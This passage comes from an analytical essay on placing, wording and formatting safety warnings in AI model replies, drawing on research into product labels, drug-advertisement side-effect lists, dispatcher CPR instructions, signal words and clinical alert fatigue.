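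Rinsing is different because the user can't do it until the remover has worked. If the instruction to rinse appears only at the top, the user has to remember it through five steps of scrubbing and waiting. It belongs in step six, before the verb "apply". "Apply the bleach to the mould. Make sure you have rinsed off the remover first" puts the warning in the right step, but too late for a reader who acts on each sentence before reading the next.

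A rough calculation shows what each copy contributes. Let *r* be the chance that the user reads the warning at the top, *m* the chance that they still have it in mind at step six, and *s* the chance that they read it in step six itself. The chance that they have the warning in mind when they pick up the bleach is then:

- *rm* with a warning only at the top
- *s* with a warning only at the step
- 1 − (1 − *rm*)(1 − *s*) with both, if reading one copy has no bearing on reading the other.

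Frantz's reading rates of 48 per cent for a separate section and 82 per cent for the directions can stand in for *r* and *s*. There is no comparable figure for *m*, so 75 per cent is an assumption. With these values, a warning at the top alone gives 36 per cent, one in the step alone gives 82, and both together give 88. The copy at the top therefore adds only about six points, and probably fewer in practice, because people who skip one warning are likely to skip the other. It adds more when users often miss the warning in the step. If only 40 per cent read the warning in step six, because they have cleaned showers before and are skimming, the copy at the top adds about 22 points.

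Some experimental evidence supports using both. Smith had people install memory in a computer, a job in which static electricity can damage the parts. Some people had more time with a manual that contained the warning, and some found a label on the product. Compliance was higher among people who had more time with the manual and among those who saw the label, and the two effects added up. Smith's explanation is that the label reminds people of something they have already learned but aren't thinking about. An explicit label worked better than a general one, whatever people had seen in the manual. For the shower, this is a reason to repeat the action at step six ("rinse off all the remover") instead of writing "see the safety note above".

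The best place for a warning also depends on how much the reader already knows. Benysh, in *The effects of knowledge type and warning format on attention*, predicted that as people became more familiar with a procedure, working a warning into the instructions would help less and making it conspicuous would help more. Practised users don't need the steps, so they have little reason to read a warning inside them. Smith cites a 1995 experiment in which a warning on the product produced more compliance than one on the box or in the manual, and was the only version that reached the more expert users. An assistant can't label the product. The closest equivalent is to put the warning in a line that even a skimming reader will probably see, which again favours a copy at the top.

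Most cases follow from this. The warning goes only at the top if the danger is already present, as with the alarm, or if the reader can deal with it completely before starting. It goes only at the step if the precaution is part of the action, needs no preparation, and would do limited harm if missed. It goes in both places if missing it could cause serious injury and the reader has to prepare for it early and act on it late. The shower needs both, and its opening line can be short: "These two products give off a poisonous gas if they mix, so open a window now and rinse thoroughly before step six." Few procedures have more than one or two hazards that justify repeating a warning, and a reply that repeated every caution about gloves and slippery floors would run into the problem with repetition that Antonecchia describes.

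### From labels and manuals to a phone screen

Strawbridge's finding about embedding probably applies to chat replies, but the finding that top, middle and bottom were equally good probably doesn't, since a phone shows only part of a long reply at a time. In 2024, ANSI published a separate standard for electronic media, Z535.7. ANSI notes that, unlike with print, users may not be able to view all the information at once, they reach it in no fixed order, and it looks different on different devices in ways the manufacturer doesn't control. An assistant likewise controls what comes first in a reply, but not how much of it fits on the first screen.

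Putting a warning in the directions has an advantage over a separate warning section because people read directions to get the job done. That motive is surely as strong in someone who has just typed a question. Physical interruption has no direct counterpart in text, since a paragraph can't physically block an action.

It is much less certain that the compliance rates carry over. The human factors website Visual Expert objects that people in a study make deliberate choices and bear no real burden, whereas following a warning outside the laboratory usually takes extra effort. Frantz's cover story and hidden camera partly address this objection, because his participants were thinking about the sink and not about safety. But they were still students using a mock product, and opening a window took them almost no effort, far less than leaving the house at night would.

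The participants were not frightened or unwell either. Stress could make people act on the first thing they read, which would make position more important. Or it could make them look for the fix they had in mind, which would favour a warning tied to that fix. A test could create mild stress without real danger. In *The Influence of Time Stress and Location on Behavioral Warning Compliance*, some participants did a chemistry task to a time limit with the experimenter standing beside them, while others had no time limit and an experimenter out of view. The warning to wear a mask and gloves was either on a posted sign or within the task instructions. Researchers could apply the same kind of stress while people follow one of two versions of the shower answer, using a pair of harmless liquids.

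A conversation allows a kind of timing that a printed page doesn't. ANSI mentions that electronic media can provide information that depends on the user's situation, which print often can't. An assistant can send steps one to five, ask whether the remover is off the tiles, and hold back the bleach step until the user answers. That comes closer to the label across the drawer than any formatting could. For the alarm, the assistant would tell the user to leave and hold back the battery advice until the user writes from outside. Some users will find the waiting tiresome and ask for all eight steps at once. The warning then has to go back into the text, at the top and at step six.

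## When extra text weakens a warning and when it helps

The opening line suggested for the shower answer gives an instruction and explains that the two products give off a poisonous gas if they mix. A writer could cut the explanation to save space, or add the name of the gas, the symptoms it causes and what to do after breathing it in. Each addition might help the user understand the danger, but it also gives them more to read.

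Extra text can weaken a warning by drawing attention away from it, so that readers miss or forget it. It can also make a danger they have noticed seem less serious, and placing the warning better may not prevent that.

### Competition for attention

Even people who read a whole document remember only part of it. In the pilot study *Impact of patient information leaflets on pain medication intake behavior*, 18 people read the leaflet for the painkiller diclofenac and then recalled, on average, about eight of the 23 side effects it mentioned. If all 23 were equally memorable, a reader would have about a one in three chance of recalling any particular one. Readers probably remember grave effects more often than that, but they would still have many other details to remember alongside a critical instruction in the same leaflet.

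Shortening a list of risks seems to help. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, showed a television drug advertisement to 1,500 American adults with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Some saw the original risk statement, while others saw one cut down to the serious risks and those a patient could act on. People who saw the shorter statement remembered the risks better and were also better at recognising the drug's benefits, so the cut apparently made the whole advertisement easier to take in. Some versions added a line saying that the drug had other risks. Between 63 and 70 per cent of people recognised that line afterwards, and it did not make the rest harder to understand.

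US policy on drug advertisements is moving the other way, toward longer warnings. The federal health department, HHS (2025), announced that the advertisements would have to carry full safety warnings. Companies had been able to leave some of the warnings to a website or telephone line. According to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026), the administration planned to propose the rule in December 2026, arguing that consumers need complete information to make informed decisions. Some drug-law experts replied that the detail could confuse people and make the advertisements unrealistically long. In its 2015 guidance on print advertisements, the Food and Drug Administration had preferred a brief summary of the most important risks.

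Research on park signs gives a rough idea of how much text people will read. Towner (2019), in *Expository Warnings in Public Recreation and Tourism Spaces*, cites studies in which visitors spent 25 to 30 seconds on signs near a visitor centre and 10 to 15 seconds on signs along a trail. At the reading speed assumed earlier for reply B, 10 to 15 seconds is enough to read about 40 to 60 words. Reply A has 63 words, while reply C takes over two minutes to read. One of those studies also found that when a sign carried more than two messages, readers paid less attention to each message and remembered less of its content.

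The number of messages may matter more than the number of words. Towner also cites experiments in which people were more likely to read a longer warning, perhaps because they assumed that a long warning meant a dangerous product. That assumption makes less sense with an AI assistant, which may write as much about choosing a battery as about escaping a gas leak.

### Dilution of judged severity

The *dilution effect* is the tendency for people to make less extreme judgments when weak or irrelevant evidence is added to strong evidence. Earlier research had mostly used irrelevant details, in judgments such as whether a suspect was guilty. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether relevant but weak information has the same effect. Drug advertisements suited this test because they list minor side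 effects such as dry mouth beside grave ones such as suicidal thoughts.

In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation, which made it three seconds shorter. Everyone then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. Further experiments used other drugs and formats, including a Drug Facts Box, which is a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms.

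| Drug | Format | Average severity, full list | Average severity, major effects only | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | Audio advertisement | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta | Print advertisement | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify | Drug Facts Box | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta | Advertisement text | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (invented) | Short description | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

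The full list made the side effects seem less severe in every experiment. Pooling these experiments with one more gave an effect of *d* = 0.285, where *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw only the major effects would rate them as more severe than a random person who saw the full list about 58 per cent of the time. That is a small shift, but in the Cymbalta experiment, text making up less than 4 per cent of the advertisement was enough to cause one.

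People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement gave the major side effects less weight, but not because of inattention. They correctly recalled more of those effects than people who heard the shorter version, 3.18 against 2.78 on average. People who recalled more major effects also rated the drug's side effects as more severe, but only in the group that heard the shorter version.

Sivanathan and Kakkar explain this by averaging. On this account, people arrive at an overall judgment roughly as follows:

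judged severity = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is how severe the first side effect seems and *w*₁ is how much weight the person gives it, and so on down the list. Adding headaches to the list can lower a person's rating of a drug's severity if they average the harms, but not if they add them up. For Xylopinol, people rated four grave effects at 5.85, and the same four plus headache and dry mouth at 5.52. Suppose the two minor effects would each score 2 alone. If people had given all six equal weight, the rating would have fallen to about 4.6. The actual drop is consistent with people giving each minor effect about a fifth of the weight of a grave one.

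Averaging may be a reasonable way to judge how serious a drug's side effects are, since people may take the question to mean how serious they typically are, and adding dry mouth does make the typical effect milder. Averaging is harder to defend as a way to judge safety, because nothing on the longer list makes the drug safer. Yet participants in the Concerta experiment who saw the full list also rated the drug safer to take (3.47 against 3.14 out of 7).

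The evidence that dilution changes decisions is weaker. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the full list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Sivanathan and Kakkar rely on an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowers judged severity and people who judge the side effects less severe like the drug more. The link between judged severity and liking the drug is only a correlation. Betts and colleagues found that the type of statement affected judged severity only among participants with depression.

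Sivanathan and Kakkar also tested two possible remedies. In a separate test with about 200 people, putting the minor effects before or after the major ones made no significant difference. Emphasis did help. When the Xylopinol description gave all six effects but set the grave ones in larger, bold red type, the severity rating rose to 5.84, almost the same as with the grave ones alone. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* also found, in an experiment, that more prominent risk information made the side effects of an acid-reflux drug seem more serious.

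Dilution is most likely if the reply to the user with the alarm lists possible reasons for the noise. "It could be a flat battery, a unit at the end of its life or carbon monoxide" is accurate, but a reader who averages the seriousness of the three will be less worried than one who is told only about the gas. If order makes no difference, putting carbon monoxide first won't prevent this.

### Leaving out the rescue breaths

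Emergency dispatchers must decide how much to tell a frightened caller, and researchers have studied how their instructions affect survival. When someone's heart stops, a caller can keep blood moving by pressing hard on the chest until an ambulance arrives. Standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alternates 30 compressions with two rescue breaths. Over the phone, a dispatcher can teach the caller both steps or only the compressions.

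In three randomised trials pooled by Hüpfl, Selig and Nagele (2010), 211 of 1,500 patients (14 per cent) survived with compressions alone, compared with 178 of 1,531 (12 per cent) with standard CPR. That is one extra survivor for every 41 patients, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20 patients to 1,250, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. Hüpfl and colleagues also pooled seven observational studies and found no difference, with 8 per cent surviving either way. However, as BMJ's *Chest-compression-only CPR encouraged for out-of-hospital arrest* (2011) points out, none of those studies looked at CPR guided by a dispatcher.

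Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Compression-only or standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2025) pooled four randomised trials and found the same 22 per cent relative increase in survival to hospital discharge, but no significant difference in survival with good brain function or in any other outcome. A larger analysis of 232,655 cases, summarised in HCN's *Bystander sCPR and Chest Compression-Only CPR Yield Similar Outcomes in OHCA*, combined five trials with 13 observational studies and found no significant differences between the two methods.

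The advantage of compressions alone seems to depend on who is doing the CPR. ODPHP's *Continuous Chest Compression Versus Interrupted Chest Compression for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* summarises a 2017 review in which compressions alone gave better survival when untrained bystanders followed telephone instructions. Professionals did slightly worse when they gave breaths without pausing compressions than when they paused. That is a different comparison, but it shows that the best procedure for an expert isn't necessarily the best one to teach a stranger over the phone. Karolinska Institute's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial that compares compressions alone with standard CPR when bystanders already have training.

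These trials changed the task as well as the wording. A caller who skips the breaths has less to listen to, interrupts the compressions less, and doesn't have to give a stranger mouth-to-mouth. Any of these differences could account for the extra survivors. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to compare a short script and a long one that teach the same procedure.

*Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that dispatch protocols with fewer questions shortened the time to recognise a cardiac arrest and begin compressions. In one of the studies it covers, each 30-second delay in recognition was associated with a 3 per cent decrease in good neurological recovery. The evidence on giving instructions for rescue breaths is mixed. These instructions may cause further delay, but some studies found better outcomes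 with conventional CPR, which includes breaths. In one of those studies, conventional CPR was feasible in only 10 per cent of cases.

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews this evidence for the bodies that write CPR guidelines, recommends that dispatchers teach untrained callers compressions alone. As *Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival* explains, the committee puts a high value on getting compressions started and a low value on the possible harm of delaying breaths. It accepts leaving out a possibly useful action because explaining it could delay an essential one. The battery advice is easier to leave out than the breaths, because the user loses nothing by getting it an hour later.

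### When a longer warning works better

A warning can also be too short to be useful. In 2016 an alligator killed a two-year-old at Disney's resort in Florida, where the signs told visitors not to swim but didn't mention alligators. The child had been standing at the edge of the water, ankle deep at most, filling a bucket. Towner argues that the child's parents would hardly have called that swimming. According to the official report on the death, alligators routinely hunt along the shore. A sign that included this fact would have been longer, but parents could have inferred from it that the water's edge was dangerous too.

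Towner tested a similar contrast using the wording of two bison warnings from Yellowstone National Park. The short one told visitors not to approach wildlife. The long one described the animals' size, speed and unpredictability, and said that bison had gored people. In an online survey, Towner showed each of 303 people one of the texts, in the same plain design, and asked what it meant to them. Towner then sorted the 291 usable answers by how far they went beyond the text.

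About two-thirds of respondents paraphrased the message, whichever sign they had seen. A quarter of those who saw the short sign only repeated its key words, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw the long one. Among readers of the long sign, 20 per cent applied the warning to a new situation or a specific action, such as not trying to pet the animals, compared with 8 per cent for the short sign. Readers of the long sign were also more likely to mention keeping a safe distance, and they described the consequences in concrete words such as "gore" rather than "hurt".

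The survey is decent evidence that explanation improves understanding, but weak evidence about safety. Everyone had been asked to read the sign, so the survey didn't test whether longer text puts people off reading. Someone who only repeats "do not approach wildlife" may also know exactly what to do. The signs had different signal words, and the survey didn't measure how people behave around real bison. Even the long text could be read in the 10 to 15 seconds that people give a sign on a trail, so the survey can't show what happens with 3,000 characters.

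Research on *explicitness*, or how specifically a warning states the danger and the action to take, more firmly supports some kinds of detail. Wogalter's review gives "Severe lung injury can result" as a more explicit warning than "You could be injured". According to Wogalter and colleagues, experiments have linked explicit warnings with better understanding of the hazard, stronger intentions to be careful and greater use of protective equipment. They still advise keeping the hazard description short enough that people will bother to read it.

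Explicit wording often takes no extra space. Towner cites a finding by Frantz that "wear rubber gloves and protective glasses" worked better than "avoid contact with eyes and skin", though both phrases have six words. The explicit phrase tells readers what to put on, so they don't have to work out how to avoid contact. On a medicine label, "eight hours of sleep" is no harder to read than "adequate sleep", and a driver can check whether they have had it.

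Andrews reports that people understand specific disclosures better than general advice such as "consult your doctor", and disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. He warns against using length to make a disclosure more specific. Much of the research he reviews concerns television advertisements, where viewers can't slow down or reread. People reading a chat reply can, so a ten-word limit is probably too strict there. But his basic advice to replace vague words with specific ones before adding more still makes sense.

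### Words that help the reader act

What the added words are about explains much of the apparent conflict. All the extra text on the long bison sign is about one instruction, to keep away. The side-effect lists add more items to remember and weigh, and the rescue breaths add a second task. This is an inference from separate studies that measured different things, since none of them added both kinds of text to the same warning. But it gives writers a practical test, which is to ask whether the reader would be less likely to act, or slower to act, without each added sentence.

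Every sentence of reply A passes. "Go outside now" says what to do and how soon. The second sentence says to call the emergency services from outside, so the user doesn't stay in the house looking for the number. The third gives the reason, which B and C leave out. Without it, the user could think the advice is for someone else, as a parent might decide that "no swimming" is meant only for swimmers. The fourth tells the user not to do what they had asked how to do.

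The text after A's first two sentences seems worth keeping, especially because the user can be on their feet after the first sentence. Cutting it would leave 17 words and reduce the reading time from 16 seconds to about four. If anything, A should be slightly longer. It says that gas may be building up but not that the gas can kill, which may not be obvious to a person with a mild headache. "Carbon monoxide can kill you" would add five words.

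Reply C is more than seven times as long as reply A, but A has more than three times as much text about the danger because C contains only A's first two sentences on leaving. A reward model with a length bias and a length adjustment meant to correct that bias both respond to total length, which doesn't show this difference.

The rest of C covers batteries, testing, installation and servicing. This text comes after the instruction, so it can't stop the user from reaching the instruction. It can still do harm by making the noise seem like a maintenance problem and by explaining how to open the case, which gives someone who half believes the warning a reason to stay and try. There is no direct evidence for either effect. The drug experiments make the first plausible, though a list of side effects is very different from a paragraph about battery types.

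So A is probably the better reply, but it differs from C both in having the explanation and in lacking the battery advice. A fair test of the extra text would put all four of A's sentences at the front of C and compare that version with A. If readers left the house equally often with both, the battery advice would be harmless after A's sentences, and the user could keep it for later. If fewer left with the longer version, the assistant should save the advice until the user writes from outside.

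## Signal words, formatting and too many warnings

Replies A to D have no formatting. A writer could put WARNING in front of "Go outside now", make the sentence bold or give it its own line. These changes add one word at most, so they avoid the trade-off between brevity and explanation. They may still have little effect, because readers don't understand everything a signal word is meant to convey, and because people stop responding to emphasis they see everywhere.

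### What the signal words stand for

The ANSI Z535 series, which includes the standard for manuals, ties each signal word to a level of risk. In Compliance Magazine's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels* explains that this risk depends on how severe and how probable an injury would be if someone ignored the message. The meanings and colours below come from Z535.4, the standard for product labels, which ANSI last revised in 2023. The examples are only illustrations.

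| Signal word | What happens if people don't avoid the hazard | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANGER | Death or serious injury will result | Red | Running a petrol generator in a closed room |
| WARNING | Death or serious injury could result | Orange | Applying bleach over acidic limescale remover |
| CAUTION | Minor or moderate injury could result | Yellow | Getting limescale remover on bare skin |
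| NOTICE | No physical injury | Blue | Splashing bleach on a coloured bath mat |

DANGER and WARNING cover the same injuries and differ only in how likely those injuries are, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in how severe the injuries are. MySafetySign's *Definitions for Danger, Warning, Caution Signs that follow ANSI Z535 Standards* quotes a rule that limits DANGER to "the most extreme situations". The user's alarm may only have a flat battery, so the instruction to leave would probably be labeled WARNING, even though the gas can kill.

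### What readers make of them

Two reviews from 2002 disagree about how well people understand this scale. Wogalter and colleagues write that research has consistently found, with few exceptions, that DANGER suggests the greatest hazard and NOTICE the least, while the difference between WARNING and CAUTION is less clear. Young and colleagues report that people commonly perceive no consistent or meaningful difference among the three main words, or among the colours, with the possible exception of red.

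The reviews do agree that readers can't reliably tell whether WARNING or CAUTION is more serious. Mistakes matter most here, in the middle of the scale, because under the standard WARNING can mean death and CAUTION no more than moderate injury. When the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, developed air-bag labels for sun visors, it ran its own focus groups on colours and signal words, and it also explicitly rejected the idea that consumers distinguish between WARNING and CAUTION.

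Having a signal word may matter more than the choice of word. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which adding one made a warning more effective and made the hazard seem greater.

### Ratings and behaviour

In most of this research, people rated how hazardous a label looked or said whether they would obey it. Far fewer studies observed what people did, and the two methods can give sharply different results. The chemical-mixing experiment described earlier, in which nobody looked at the sign on the wall before starting, also compared two sign designs. One was plain black text on white, and the other had an orange background and the word WARNING. The design made no difference during the task, but when participants were asked afterwards how likely they would be to wear the gloves and goggles, they gave the orange sign 87.6 out of 100 and the plain one 69.1.

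Young and colleagues gathered several such comparisons between ANSI-style warnings and plainer ones:

- Hathaway and Dingus watched 420 racquetball players near signs about protective eyewear. Ten per cent complied with the plain sign and ten per cent with the ANSI-style one.
- Shaver and Braun put scaffolding in front of a building with three doors and observed 4,620 people. A sign telling them to use the centre door made more of them avoid the hazard, but a signal word, a symbol and colour added nothing.
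- Ford moved the lap-belt warning in its Escort cars closer to the ANSI style between the 1991 and 1994 models. In crash records, 58 per cent of front-seat occupants had worn the lap belt in the 1991 cars, and 58 per cent in the 1994 ones.

The two filing-cabinet labels fit the pattern too. Far fewer people followed the one with an orange ANSI-style header, but the tasks also differed, so the header may not be the cause.

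None of these studies was designed to test the standard. In the racquetball and chemical experiments, hardly anyone responded to either version, and a better format can't help if people don't look at the warning. The scaffold study is harder to dismiss because people did respond to the sign, and equally to both designs. Where the wording differed, the ANSI-style warning usually had the stronger wording, which should have helped it. *Comparison of ANSI and ISO Standard Formats on People's Response* (Shaver, Young and colleagues, 2006) later compared four label formats directly. Laypeople expected the format to affect whether others noticed and obeyed the warning, but actual compliance did not differ significantly.

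There is better evidence that formatting helps people notice a warning. Wogalter and colleagues recommend large, bold print, strong contrast and borders, and cite a study in which passers-by were more likely to look at signs with thick, coloured borders. They also cite Strawbridge's experiment as evidence that people are more likely to read a conspicuous warning, though highlighting had no effect on compliance in that experiment. In C-HIP terms, formatting mainly affects the attention switch stage, and the later stages depend on the wording.

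Warnings can work, despite the poor results for ANSI formats. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997), the meta-analysis of 15 studies mentioned earlier, found that they do increase safe behavior. A much larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), drew 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. It separates labels meant to make people cut down on something or give it up from labels about using a product safely.

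| Outcome | Labels about cutting down or stopping (*r*) | Labels about safe use (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.39 is substantial. If half of a group saw a label and half of the whole group behaved safely, it would mean that about 70 per cent of those who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't. For a correlation of 0.18, the figures would be 59 and 41 per cent. It is encouraging that the instruction to leave the house is closer to safe use than to giving up smoking, but most labels ask for something easier than leaving the house at night.

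### When a signal appears everywhere

*Habituation* means that people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequences. *Over-warning* is giving so many warnings that people discount even the important ones. Warning researchers have long known that the more familiar people are with a product or situation, the less likely they are to notice, read, recall or obey its warnings. *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* (2003) calls this related pattern the familiarity effect.

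Even a reader with perfect attention would have reason to discount an overused signal. Let *p* be the share of replies that contain a critical instruction, *h* the share of those replies that carry the word WARNING, and *f* the share of all other replies that carry it. When a reader sees the word, the chance that the reply contains a critical instruction is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one reply in 50 contains a critical instruction, and the assistant always marks it with a signal word. If no other reply carries the word, the chance that a marked reply contains a critical instruction is 100 per cent. If a tenth of the others carry it, the chance falls to 17 per cent, and if half do, to 4 per cent. If every reply carries it, the chance is 2 per cent, the same as before the reader saw the word. The warning on a critical instruction is equally true in all four cases, but a reader who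 has learned from experience has less reason to stop for it as more of the other replies carry the word.

Hospitals have this problem on a large scale. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's other medicines and displays an alert if it may interact badly with one of them. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same checking service. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity, which is called *tiering*, and the other did not.

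| | Tiered alerts | Untiered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100 per cent acceptance rate at the tiered hospital is not evidence that doctors paid attention to the most severe alerts, because those alerts were hard stops, which did not let the doctor go ahead with the order. The moderately severe alerts make a better comparison, and doctors accepted nearly three times as many of them at the tiered hospital. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same comparison, suggests that doctors there were less tired of alerts because fewer alerts interrupted their work. That is plausible, but with only two hospitals, differences in staff or patients could also have contributed.

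A severity label doesn't work by itself. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than lesser ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* evaluated a system at a large teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of the 38,409 alerts it classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021.

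Most of those doctors were probably right. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2 per cent of cases. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts, and the software didn't take patients' test results into account. Many alerts in the top tier didn't belong there. Doctors can also override an alert without ignoring it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts, most often saying that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended.

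Some evidence contradicts the fear of over-warning. Main and Darke (2020), in *Crying Wolf or Ever Vigilant*, varied the number and strength of the warnings people saw for some products, then tested their response to a warning about a different product. The earlier warnings made people take the later risk more seriously and behave more safely. Main and Darke attribute this to a self-protective goal that carries over from one warning to the next.

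An experiment like this can't reproduce a year of needless alerts, from which the doctors had learned that most alerts required no action. A few well-founded warnings may make people more careful for a while, but people learn to ignore warnings after a long run of unnecessary ones. An assistant that someone uses every day for recipes and emails is more like the hospital software than the experiment.

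### Disclaimers and warnings in AI answers

Assistants attach fewer generic disclaimers to medical answers than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched the outputs of successive models for disclaimers, such as statements that the answer is no substitute for medical advice. The share of language-model outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

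Sharma and colleagues see the decline as a loss of protection and want disclaimers adapted to the clinical context of each answer. But a model can drop "I am not a doctor" and still tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the disclaimer count doesn't show how often models did that. If anything, fewer routine disclaimers should make a real instruction easier to notice.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that readers have not lost much. In the largest, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three. The first banner stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to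 relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two more explicit banners lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. But none of the banners reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the conflict. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on how far people thought they were in the right, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation, so a lack of prominence is unlikely to explain these results. It described the chatbot's general habits but did not point to anything wrong in the advice the person was reading.

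Disclaimers inside the answer have done little better. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies, seven with a disclaimer, about chest pain, rashes and other complaints. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. People trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but 27 per cent still judged the inaccurate reply about chest pain to be accurate. The replies varied in several ways at once and everyone saw them in the same order, so the effect of a disclaimer is hard to isolate.

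Only one of these experiments varied formatting. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold, 3.26 for the banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer, with no significant difference. The 3.12 average casts doubt on the other three, since people can't have been influenced by a disclaimer they never saw. Some participants trusted the text more because they took a disclaimer as a mark of honesty.

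All three experiments tested statements about the assistant or the status of its advice. A statement such as "This may be inaccurate" gives readers no action to take, unlike an instruction such as "go outside now". The results are a good reason not to open a reply with a disclaimer, but they don't show how readers would respond to a critical instruction in bold. The older research on labels is the best available guide to that.

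### Bold text, capitals, headings and the first line

A chat assistant has fewer tools than a label designer and usually can't print an orange panel. It writes text with marks for bold, headings and lists, and the app controls how they appear. If the app reads the reply aloud, the bold is lost. Wording and sentence order stay the same on any device, so formatting should support them and never replace them.

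*A separate first line* is the most dependable visual tool. It gives the warning the blank space that the US rule on hazardous substances requires around a caution, and puts it in the best position in the reply. In the alarm example, the first sentence of reply A could go on that line.

Bold text stands out because the text around it is plain. Suppose reply B had nine bold phrases: the names of three battery types, "test button", "end of life", "ceiling", "bedroom", "once a year" and "Go outside now". If all nine attract the eye equally and a skimming reader takes in three of them, there is a one in three chance that "Go outside now" is among them. If it were the only bold phrase, any reader who looked at the bold text would see it. The reader also learns from the first few bold phrases that bold marks topics and parts in this reply, so they have no reason to expect an instruction to leave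 the house.

The same thing happens across replies. A user who has read hundreds of answers with bold key terms will not assume that a single bold sentence means danger. An assistant could reserve bold for critical instructions in every reply, but readers of ordinary answers would then lose a useful guide to the main points. A more modest rule is to drop all other bold text whenever a reply contains a critical instruction. Headings and lists can still organise the rest.

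*Capitals* suit a signal word or a very short command, such as "GO OUTSIDE NOW". ANSI recommends mixed case for the message itself and allows all capitals only for short messages or to emphasise individual words.

*Headings* that state the safety instruction itself reach even people who read only the headings. A heading such as "Safety information" makes it easy for someone who came for battery advice to skip the section, much as people skip the safety pages in a manual.

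*Lists* suit several actions that belong together. Wogalter and colleagues cite work in which people found information faster in a list of symptoms than in a paragraph, and an earlier study in which outline formats held attention longer and increased compliance. Leaving, calling and staying out could each have a line. But if the battery advice follows in the same kind of list, the three lines look like the start of a long checklist.

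A signal word adds little to a first line that already begins with a command. It helps more when the critical instruction has to come later, as in step six of the shower answer, when the reader is in the middle of a routine. The choice between DANGER and WARNING hardly matters if readers think they mean the same thing.

An assistant doesn't need all the ANSI levels either. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels hospital alerts should have. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five. Two are probably enough for a chat reply, one for the critical instruction and one for everything else. In the shower answer, the reminder about gloves would stay in plain text, the tip about the bath mat would lose any label it had, and step six would begin "WARNING: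 rinse off all the remover, then apply the bleach".

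## How preference training comes to reward length

An assistant can easily put the critical instruction on its own first line, but it will do so reliably only if training has made such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that depends on the score the reward model gives each reply. Reward models learn from comparisons in which the longer answer tends to win, and many have learned to score longer answers higher.

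### From comparisons to rewards

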